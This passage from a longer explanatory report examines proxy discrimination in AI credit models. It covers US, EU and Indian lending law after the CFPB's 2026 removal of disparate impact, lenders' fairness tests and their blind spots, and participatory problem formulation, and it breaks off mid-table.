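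The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main US law against discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011.

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", also called disparate impact. To defend a practice under this test, a lender had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful alternative could reasonably meet that need as well.

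The phone in the invented example would probably have failed this test. The approval rates at the 15% cutoff give an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. The lender could have argued that the phone predicted default, but income regularity predicted it better and gave a slightly higher ratio, 0.33. A lender that used income regularity would have had a much stronger defence, even though its ratio was also low.

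The CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B in April 2026. The agency's official text, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), now states that the act doesn't provide for the test. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. An executive order of April 2025 had already made it government policy to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

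### The argument over the act's wording

The act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and the other traits. The CFPB argues that these words refer to a lender's reasons, not to the results of its decisions. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to consequences. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of someone's race. The CFPB finds nothing similar in the lending act. It adds that the Federal Reserve relied only on committee reports, which are not law.

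The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the first lawsuit against the rule, sets out the critics' case. The Alliance points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. A Senate report on the 1976 changes cited *Griggs* as a guide and said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replies that the choice of phrase proves little, since the Court also used "because of" in *Griggs* with no apparent difference in meaning.

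The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans is a more difficult precedent for the CFPB. It has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The CFPB answers that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, which would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination. The lending act's exemptions instead let lenders do things that might otherwise count as intentional discrimination, such as asking about age for certain purposes.

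Critics also cite the lending act's clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. To them, this suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the clause may instead refer to degrees of intent, such as whether a lender acted purposefully or merely knowingly.

The Senate report is good evidence of what the act's supporters expected, but the current Supreme Court gives more weight to a law's wording. Lower-court decisions give the critics limited support. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have held, with little analysis, that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and two have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. Judges don't have to accept the CFPB's reading, since the courts have the final say on what a statute means.

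The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB fears that disparate-impact claims push lenders to take race into account when they design their policies, and deter them from using AI models that could expand credit. Critics reply that intent is very hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB responds that Congress chose to leave this gap. If its reading is right, that answers the legal question, but it doesn't address the practical problem of harm that occurs without intent, as in the phone example.

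### Lawsuits against the rule

The Alliance sued in federal court in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test for discrimination. Both firms report losing work because of the rule, so they have a commercial interest in the case. The four plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB failed to justify the change and that its acting director, Russell Vought, lacked the authority to make it.

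They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, so a ruling before then is unlikely. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which is representing the plaintiffs, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

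Even if the critics win, they may not be able to recover damages for what happens in the meantime, because the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. Other federal agencies are unlikely to enforce disparate-impact claims either. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped doing so in August 2026.

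### What US law still prohibits

Disparate treatment is still illegal. Under the new rule, a lender breaks the law if it uses a neutral variable as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic.

This wording covers a lender that deliberately uses postcodes to avoid Black customers, but probably not a model that learns to use the phone as a stand-in for a protected characteristic without anyone noticing. A harder case is a lender that discovers what the phone stands for and keeps using it because it is profitable, since that lender knows about the harm but could say it never intended it. The CFPB declined to say what evidence would prove discrimination and left that to the courts. Some lenders may decide it is safer not to check what their data stand for.

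Regulation B also restricts what lenders can put into a model directly. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count age against older applicants, but it may not use any other protected characteristic.

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans (LexBlog, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The Fair Housing Act covers disability and family status, which the lending act doesn't list, but it doesn't cover age or marital status. It would not help the Ohio hairdresser who wants to borrow $500, or a graduate refinancing a student loan.

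State law can cover those loans. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that apply to lending, housing, employment and other fields. The state maintains that the rules create no new liability, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026) notes that the underlying state law protects more characteristics than the federal lending laws do.

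The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block the New Jersey rules on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarises its complaint. According to the association:

- the rules cover credit history, minimum incomes and automated decision tools;
- a challenger can rely on census or national figures instead of the lender's own applicants, and needn't show that a gap is large;
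- in home lending, the lender must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

The association, which opposes the rules, argues that lenders could safely comply only by considering race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on that argument when the case was reported. Using census figures matters for alternative data because looking only at a lender's own applicants can miss a gap. For example, if the lender's app doesn't run on cheap phones, people who have only those phones can't apply through it.

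States can also act against individual lenders, as Massachusetts did with Earnest.

Lenders must still give applicants the reasons for a refusal. These reasons help people correct errors and see what counted against them, but they can't replace a test for disparate impact. A lender could accurately tell an applicant that their phone had lowered their score without revealing that the phone predicted default only because it stood in for group membership.

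The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images that a lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. An advert that encourages one group can't count as discouraging people outside its intended audience. Online lenders can choose very precisely who sees their adverts, and the new rule could make it harder to challenge a campaign that reaches few people from some groups.

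### New limits on programmes for disadvantaged groups

The lending act lets lenders run "special purpose credit programmes" for people with particular needs. Until 2026, a for-profit lender could reserve such a programme for a group such as Black or female business owners if people in that group would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms under the lender's usual standards.

For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a credit programme for disadvantaged borrowers. They can use another protected characteristic, such as age, only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of it. Borrowers must also be otherwise unable to get such credit from the lender, so being offered worse terms is no longer enough. Nonprofit programmes and those authorised by law don't face these new limits. The CFPB also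 withdrew its earlier guidance on setting up such programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

Upstart planned to offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by census tract. The plan might not now qualify as a special purpose programme, because many of those applicants could have borrowed from Upstart anyway at a higher rate. Without that status, using location to help particular racial groups could count as an intentional proxy, since the rule covers advantages as well as disadvantages. Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving colleges might face the same objection. The rule may therefore prohibit deliberate attempts to offset an accidental proxy, even though it does not prohibit the accidental proxy itself.

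### The European Union

EU law restricts the data that lenders use, gives borrowers rights over automated decisions and regulates the models. It also bans indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact, by race or sex in services.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026, limits the data lenders may use to judge borrowers. They must use relevant and accurate information about borrowers' income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may collect only what is necessary and proportionate. They may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, or take information from social networks. Lenddo's original model would break the rule on social networks. Lenders would also struggle to defend screen resolution and typing habits as information about someone's finances.

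Bank statements are less clear-cut, because a payment to a mosque is a real expense but also suggests the borrower's religion. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about officials' declarations of interests, that data can count as sensitive if they reveal such a trait indirectly. By that reasoning, a lender may need to remove some payees before it scores an account.

Two later rulings concern credit scores and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that sells scores therefore can't avoid these rules by leaving the final decision to its customers.

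The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a company used their data to reach a result. A complex formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. That could mean telling the hairdresser what her predicted risk would have been without the two overdrafts. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

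The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Their developers must check the training data for bias and make sure the data represent the people the system will score. Before first using such a system, a lender must identify which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. These duties don't apply to systems that only detect fraud, so they might not cover a rule that flags several neighbours sharing a phone.

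As passed, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Phone data in India

The Indian central bank's Digital Lending Directions of 2025 bar lending apps from accessing files, photos, contact lists, call logs and telephone functions on a borrower's phone. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, with the borrower's explicit consent, to sign them up and confirm their identity. Borrowers can refuse consent for particular data, withdraw it later and have the app delete what it holds.

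Limits on the data lenders can access keep some proxies out of the model, without anyone having to prove intent to discriminate or measure a gap between groups. They don't remove proxies from the data that lenders can still collect, such as bank transactions.

### Must lenders consult the people affected?

US federal lending law doesn't require a lender to consult borrowers before it uses a model. Even for a special purpose programme, which exists to help a particular group, the lender can rely on its own research or on government reports. New Jersey's rules, as the mortgage bankers describe them, cover a practice's effects and justification but not who helped to design it.

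The GDPR comes closest to requiring lenders to consult borrowers. Before a company begins extensive automated scoring that leads to significant decisions about people, it must assess the risks. As part of that assessment, it must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". This wording gives the company a lot of discretion, and the duty also gives way to commercial interests and security. If a company decides not to seek these views, EU privacy regulators advise it to record its reasons.

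The AI Act's preamble suggests that lenders could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess a system's risks, but the act doesn't require it. India's directions rely on individual consent, so a borrower can refuse to share her location, but by then the lender has already decided how to interpret it.

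## How do lenders test for proxies, and what do the tests miss?

US banks have checked their credit models for discrimination for decades, but regulators keep their examinations confidential, so outsiders have known little about how the checks work. To find out, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a team responsible for these checks. None of the interviewees came from a small institution, and some may have described their employer's work too favorably.

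Lenders did this work mainly because they feared a bad regulatory examination, and less because they feared lawsuits. One lawyer said the firm wouldn't do its review without the legal risk. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from its rules, so lenders may now do less than the interviewees described.

### Variable lists and approval gaps

A team usually starts by ranking models by risk. It looks most closely at models used to approve or price loans, because their predictions affect customers directly.

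Reviewers then remove protected characteristics and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They may also measure how strongly each one correlates with a protected characteristic. Lenders often use the results to sort variables into lists. "Green" variables have a clear and defensible link to credit, "yellow" ones need more analysis, and "red" ones can't go into a model. Reviewers can misclassify a variable if they don't know what it measures. For example, they might put a count of overdraft fees on the green list if none of them knew that it partly measures how often a bank retries a payment.

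For the riskiest models, the team also compares results between groups. It may calculate the adverse impact ratio, or divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the spread of scores. Averages of 600 and 620 with a spread of 100 would give 0.2. The team then checks whether the gap could be due to chance and whether it is big enough to matter. A gap doesn't prove discrimination. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes disparity, bias and discrimination, and points out that calling a disparity discrimination takes a judgement about values and context.

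One lender compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap, the lender considers it low-risk. The invented phone model would pass easily, even though the phone had no bearing on repayment, because it predicted average risks of 13.2% and 16.8% for groups that had defaulted at 10% and 20%. The check also depends on the lender's records being accurate, so it can't detect false labels.

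### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

When a team finds a gap, it may look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed relied on "drop-one" analysis. The team removes one variable, retrains the model, checks the gap, then puts the variable back and tries the next.

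Drop-one analysis, which removes one variable at a time to see how the predictions change, can fail when variables overlap. Suppose everyone who owns a certain brand of phone also uses its maker's email service, and nobody else does. If the lender drops either variable, the other still carries the same information. The predictions don't change in either case, so the lender would conclude that both variables are harmless.

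A few lenders search more thoroughly by building thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

Lenders mostly decide case by case how much performance to give up to narrow a gap between groups, and several accept no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another asked why a lender can't accept a loss for this purpose when it lets a model get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining it. That is a good question because it applies the lender's own standard for a trivial difference. Executives usually make the final decision, and they can keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

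Many lenders also stop the people who build models from seeing data on race, so that nobody can put it into a model. At some lenders, the builders can't see the test results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives builders a tool that estimates gaps but limits how often they can run it. Its lawyer feared that someone who ran it 150 times could use it to get at the demographic data indirectly.

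The team at one bank often doesn't run statistical tests on models that use ordinary credit data, partly because it isn't sure what it would change in response to the results.

### Lenders who think their models are already fair

Fintechs that lend through phone apps in low- and middle-income countries often do less testing. In interviews in 2023 and 2024 with 25 leaders, data scientists, investors and researchers in this business, most either hadn't considered fairness when designing their models or thought that leaving out gender was enough. Some considered their apps fair because anyone with a smartphone could download them, or because the apps reached people banks ignored.

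Nobody defined fairness as giving women and men an equal chance of a loan, and several didn't think lenders should have to correct social inequality. One chief executive argued that women in the company's markets have less money on average, so lower scores for women would be accurate. The executive also pointed out that a loan can harm someone who can't repay it. Both points are reasonable, but an accurate average doesn't show whether a particular woman's low score reflects her own income or that of other women.

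Only one interviewee described a way of measuring fairness, which was to keep profit margins in line with risk across groups of customers. A lender could meet that standard while refusing most of the women who apply, because refused applicants don't affect margins. Most interviewees were leaders rather than data scientists, so some companies may run tests that their managers didn't mention.

### A test for the most revealing value

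US lenders that do test for proxies complain that regulators never gave them a numerical target. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a way to set one. A lender finds the value of a variable that reveals the most about a group, and the variable counts as a proxy if group members make up a large enough share of the people with that value.

Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a group. If 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 have a certain value in their data, then 57% of the 105 applicants with that value belong to the group.

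The strength of this clue, which statisticians call a Bayes factor, is the rate among members divided by the rate among everyone else, or 60% / 5% = 12. Before the lender knows whether an applicant has the value, the odds that the applicant belongs to the group are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Multiplying these odds by 12 gives 12 to 9, which is the same 57% probability.

The lender chooses the smallest Bayes factor, B, that it will treat as evidence of a proxy. If the group makes up a share π of applicants, the threshold is:

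T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 10, the threshold for this group is 53%, so the value fails the test. With B = 19, which Sharma uses as an example, the threshold is 68% and the value passes. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender.

A single threshold for every group would protect small groups badly, though it would be simpler. If the threshold were always 95%, a clue would need a Bayes factor of 19 to reach it for a group that makes up half of applicants, but 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

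Variables such as the age of an account have too many values to check separately, so the lender sorts people into bands. Narrow bands can detect small clusters of people in a protected group, but they also produce more false positives. If every band held only one person, some bands would always consist entirely of group members, even if the variable were unrelated to membership.

### Why averages miss small pockets

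Correlation and similar measures describe a whole variable, so they can miss a value that few people have. Suppose 12,000 of 100,000 applicants are Black, and 100 applicants went to Howard University, 89 of them Black. The correlation between attending Howard and being Black is below 0.1, because the other 99,900 applicants dominate the calculation. But the Bayes factor is about 59. Sharma's test would flag the college, because 89% of the applicants who went there are Black and the threshold at B = 19 is 72%.

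Sharma demonstrated the problem with 10,000 artificial records, 20% of them for members of the group. The table shows the strongest links tested. AUC here measures how well the variable separates members from non-members, not defaulters from repayers.

| How the variable reveals the group | Members' share in the most revealing part | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their share rises steadily with the variable | 95% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
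| They cluster in one range of values | 91% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| One value, which 1% of people have, reveals them | 92% | 0.51 | 0.19 |

A lender that relied on AUC or correlation would catch the first variable and probably miss the other two. Another common measure, Cramér's V, picked up the cluster but missed the rare value.

Averages can also point to the wrong value. In the census data that Weerts and colleagues had used, one average measure ranked being from the United States above being from China, India or Vietnam as a clue to whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander. The measure doesn't distinguish evidence that someone belongs to a group from evidence that they don't, and it gives more weight to common values.

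Sharma's test doesn't use repayment data. In the phone example, 80% of the second group and 20% of the first own the phone, which gives a Bayes factor of 4. Irregular income has a factor of 3. With the threshold B set to 3, the test flags both variables, and with B set to 19 it flags neither, although only income affects repayment. Because the test leaves out repayment, a lender can check a variable once and apply the result to every model, but someone still has to decide whether there is a good reason to use a flagged variable.

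Sharma suggests choosing B based on variables the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, which also differ between groups. This would make decisions more consistent. It would also make the gaps lenders tolerate today the standard for new data.

### Removing a variable or adjusting it

The usual response to a proxy is to remove it, which also discards any information it carries about repayment. Sharma would adjust it instead. For example, the length of a person's credit history can reveal that they are old. If a lender recorded every history of more than 15 years as 15, the variable would reveal less about age but still distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones.

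Sharma's general method adds a correction to each person's value. A model calculates the correction from the person's other variables, and is trained to make the band of values that most reveals group membership less revealing. The model needs data on group membership for training but not for scoring applicants.

In artificial data, removing proxies that were also good predictors lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. The adjusted versions preserved 68% to 90% of that difference and passed the test. Sharma also tried the method on Californian census records, using education and other variables to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. People without a high school diploma were unusually likely to be in the category "some other race". Removing education lowered AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version preserved about three quarters of that difference and cut the largest share of any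 band made up by "some other race" from 29% to 16%. Neither experiment used loan data.

A more basic problem is that a flexible enough credit model could undo the correction, because it receives both the adjusted value and the variables that determined the correction. If an applicant has a 12-year history and their other variables produce a correction of −3, the model receives a value of 9 years, but it could infer the −3 from the other variables and recover the 12. Sharma's test checks the adjusted variable on its own, so it wouldn't detect this. Some of the accuracy that the method preserves may therefore come from the information it was meant to hide.

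Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Sharma doesn't say in the study whether Upstart uses the methods, and acknowledges that the study is written from a lender's point of view and doesn't directly represent loan applicants.

### Using race in training to remove its influence

Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, proposes training a model with race as an input and then scoring every applicant as if they were White. Prince and Schwarcz suggested a similar method that scores every applicant as if they belonged to an average group.

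The choice of group affects the predicted risk. In the phone example, a lender that treated everyone as a member of the first group would predict a 10% risk of default, when 15% actually default. Using the average would avoid that error.

Lam used a US survey of people with mortgages to test a method that trains a model with race included and then scores everyone as White. Dropping race and the 89 features (out of 1,012) that correlated with being Black made the model noticeably less accurate. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy. Lam argues that it also reduces disparate impact, but the experiment measured accuracy, not approval rates.

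The method works only if both groups include people with the same values for a variable. Very few White borrowers attended a historically Black college, so a model can't separate the effect of the college from that of race. Lam would remove those values. Lam also treats bank transactions as free of proxies, which is hard to accept because a bank statement can name a borrower's church.

Reweighing changes how much each past borrower counts in training, so that default no longer appears to depend on the group. In the usual version, the weight is the number of people there would be if default and group were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For the 2,000 borrowers in the phone example, the weights would be:

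| Past borrowers | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, repaid | 900 | 850 | 0.94 |
| First group, defaulted | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| Second group, repaid | 800 | 850 | 1.06 |
| Second group, defaulted | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |

After reweighing, phone owners and non-owners both appear to default at 15%, so phone ownership no longer helps the model predict default. Income regularity still does, though less accurately. The model would predict default rates of 6.6% for people with steady incomes and 23.2% for people with irregular ones, when the real rates are 5% and 25%.

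Results from a real lender suggest that this loss can be small. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group, even though the model didn't include sensitive traits. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 0.58.

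Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts the group and the credit model is trained to make that prediction harder, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, still better than the logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that fairness reduces accuracy less than people assume. The result covers one lender and one group, and a higher ratio doesn't show whether the newly approved borrowers could afford their loans.

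### Different cutoffs for different groups

A lender can also leave the model alone and change the cutoff. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) simulated this with US credit bureau data, grouping people by the income of their neighbourhood. Among people who went on to repay, a lender using a single cutoff would approve 91% of those in better-off areas and 85% of those in lower-income ones.

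Lowering the cutoff for the lower-income areas closed this gap and reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%. But the share of people there who got a loan and then defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%, and those who default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Meursault and colleagues also found that a machine-learning model with two cutoffs was more profitable than logistic regression with one, so a lender that upgraded its model could lower the cutoff for these areas and still earn more than before.

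The legal obstacles may be harder to overcome than the costs. Meursault and colleagues left open whether US law allowed separate cutoffs, and the CFPB's 2026 rule makes it riskier to run programmes that favour particular groups. Lam concedes that Regulation B may forbid using race in training. Many of the lenders Black and colleagues studied avoid using protected characteristics to repair a model while building it, but some will use them to choose between finished models. This is why lenders so often remove variables or search for alternative models.

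### Race guessed from names and addresses

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally don't know applicants' race, so they estimate it. The standard method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the applicant's area. A newer version adds first names.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compares the newer version's labels with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) as White, and about 7% of White voters as Black.

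Errors like these can hide a gap. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply, and the lender approves 60% of the Black applicants and 70% of the White applicants. The real adverse impact ratio is 0.86. If the labels are wrong at the rates above, and the errors are unrelated to who gets approved, the lender will measure approval rates of about 61% and 67%. The measured ratio will be 0.90, just high enough to avoid investigation under Relman Colfax's threshold.

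In practice, the errors are often related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to typical car insurance prices in their areas. Using estimated race made the price gap between Black and White people look 29% bigger than it was, and the gap between Asian and White people 14% smaller. The method more easily identifies Black people who live in mostly Black areas, where insurance may cost more, and tends to miss those who live elsewhere. A lender therefore can't assume that estimated race understates a gap.

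Sharma shows how to correct for some of the error in estimating who belongs to a group. Suppose the method gives every group member a 90% chance of belonging and everyone else a 10% chance. A band that is 95% group members will then appear to be 86%, so the lender should lower its threshold. But this correction fails when the variable under test also helped to produce the estimate. For example, a lender can't reliably test whether location stands in for race if it guessed race from addresses.

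### Combinations that pass every test

In the earlier example of weak clues that add up, 101 variables together identified a person's group 98% of the time. Each had a Bayes factor of only 1.5, so all 101 could pass Sharma's test.

Sharma relies on approval-gap tests to catch these combinations. A lender could also train a model to predict a borrower's group from all the variables together. But if ability to repay differs between groups, even a good set of variables will help predict the group, and the lender won't know which part of the information to remove.

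Equal approval rates aren't conclusive either. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) matched each person with someone from another group who had similar finances and the same recorded outcome. They then compared how much each variable had contributed to the two predictions. A model might approve one applicant because of their credit score and income, and the other because of their job history and collateral. Popoola and Sheppard found substantial differences of this kind in models that earlier methods had adjusted to produce fairer results.

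Matching people by their finances could expose unequal treatment that an approval-gap test would miss, but someone has to choose which variables count as "finances". Popoola and Sheppard leave out home addresses and colleges because these can be proxies, so their method depends on much the same kind of judgement as a green list.

### Groups nobody listed

US lenders mostly test for gaps by race and sex. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms had little interest in other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied. Information about disability is also much harder to get. Each extra group makes the gaps harder to fix, since narrowing one can widen another.

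The number of possible groups grows quickly when traits combine. Kim and colleagues could detect the gap for young married borrowers in Spain only because they had data on both age and marital status.

Many of the people whom lenders may misjudge by using alternative data belong to groups that are not named in any law. Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 66% of women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.94. One woman in ten shares her phone with relatives, and the lender approves only 30% of these women, compared with 70% of the others. The overall ratio looks acceptable, and the data don't show who shares a phone. To find the problem, the lender would have to know that people share phones, suspect that this lowers their scores, and find a way to record it.

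### People missing from the test data

Lenders don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which limits their tests as well as the training of their models. If a lender turned away 100 women who share phones, and 80 of them would have been reliable borrowers, its records would not show those 80 mistakes. Popoola and Sheppard's matching has the same weakness, because it requires data on who repaid.

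People who never apply are even harder to find. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men want a loan, but the lender's app doesn't run on the phones of 400 of the women and 100 of the men. If the lender approves 70% of the applicants of each sex, the adverse impact ratio is 1. But only 42% of the women who want a loan get one, compared with 63% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. Census figures might show that the lender has surprisingly few female customers, but not that the app is the reason.

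## How can borrowers help to define the problem before a model is built?

Lenders run most of their fairness tests on a finished model, after someone has decided what the model should predict, which records it should use and how people can apply. In this earlier step, which researchers call problem formulation, a team turns a goal into an outcome a model can predict and picks the data. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to find creditworthy people. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the lender might predict the probability of a missed payment instead.

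The outcome a lender chooses to predict can by itself create a gap between groups. Suppose a lender has 100 salaried borrowers and 100 farm workers whose employers pay them after the harvest. In each group, five people never repay. Another five salaried borrowers and 30 farm workers repay two weeks late. If default means missing a due date, the default rates are 10% and 35%. If it means falling 90 days behind, both are 5%. A test of the finished model would use the same definition as the training data, so farm workers would still appear riskier. A farm worker could have explained the late payments before anyone trained a model, and the lender could have moved the due date.

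### How a goal changes on its way to a model

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed such decisions at a US company they call CarCorp. It sells car dealers the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or limited credit. One of the two researchers spent six months working as a data scientist for CarCorp's parent company.

CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance, so they planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers shared their past decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as rough ranges. Analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team tried to predict who was above 500. The models did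 little better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

Each change was a sensible response to missing data, but together they changed who could benefit. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cutoff, someone with a score of 480 might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would also have copied any bias in the dealers' past decisions. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either version.

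### Spending as a stand-in for need

The best-known failure of this kind comes from health care. Many US health systems chose patients with complex needs for extra help using an algorithm that predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

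*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) traces the error to an unspoken belief that people with greater needs would have spent more on care, whatever their background. The paper calls such beliefs causal theories. People form them from their own experience, and the managers, analysts and engineers who define a problem often haven't lived like the people their system will affect. Martin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, think the designers would probably have avoided the error if Black Americans who had used the health system had helped to define the problem.

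That is plausible but unproven. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness in patients' records, which a workshop could not have done. Patients could have explained much earlier why a very sick person might rarely see a doctor, but they could have connected this to the algorithm only if the designers had told them it would predict spending. Similarly, a woman who changed her number to escape an abusive partner can't object to a lender's use of SIM age unless the lender tells her about it.

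### Building a model with the people it describes

In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues propose community based system dynamics, a method in which community members draw and simulate the causes and feedback loops behind a problem. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. They trace the method to Jay Forrester's work in the 1950s, which showed that puzzling swings in companies' inventories and orders came from managers overlooking the effects of their own decisions. When Forrester later modelled cities, critics objected that the model reflected the modellers' assumptions and ignored those of residents. Others in the field then developed ways to build models in groups.

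Suppose a lender plans to offer small loans based on mobile-money records. It would start by recruiting people who know how money moves through households like those it wants to serve. Its current customers are the easiest to find, but recruiting only them would leave out people who are already missing from its data. It would also need people it has refused, people who share a phone and people whose phones can't run its app.

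The next step is to train both the organisers and the participants. *Using community-based system dynamics modeling to understand the complex systems* describes a project on health in Latin American cities, in which the research team practised drawing diagrams in a two-and-a-half-day session before inviting anyone else. *Using a community-based system dynamics approach for understanding inclusion and wellbeing* reports that three local staff in a refugee camp in eastern Africa took a one-day course and then ran sessions with a researcher over two weeks. The team adapted the exercises for people with limited literacy. This method is meant to teach participants to build and criticise models themselves, whereas an ordinary interview only collects what they know.

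The group then defines the problem by drawing a graph of something that has changed over time, with one line for the future they hope for and another for the future they fear. Modellers call this the reference mode. The lender might draw the number of loans it makes. Borrowers might prefer the number of families who can get through an emergency without falling behind on rent. By the lender's measure, the people in Nairobi who were juggling loans from five or six companies would count as a success. Martin and colleagues warn against choosing a measure just because data on it already exist.

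### The lending diagram

Participants next list the factors that affect the problem and join them with arrows to make a causal loop diagram. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two factors change in the same direction if everything else stays the same. A minus sign means that they change in opposite directions. Martin and colleagues give a deliberately simple diagram of lending based on credit scores, which has these links:

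| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loans received | Borrowers | + |
| Borrowers | Payments made | + |
| Payments made | Average credit score | +, after a delay |
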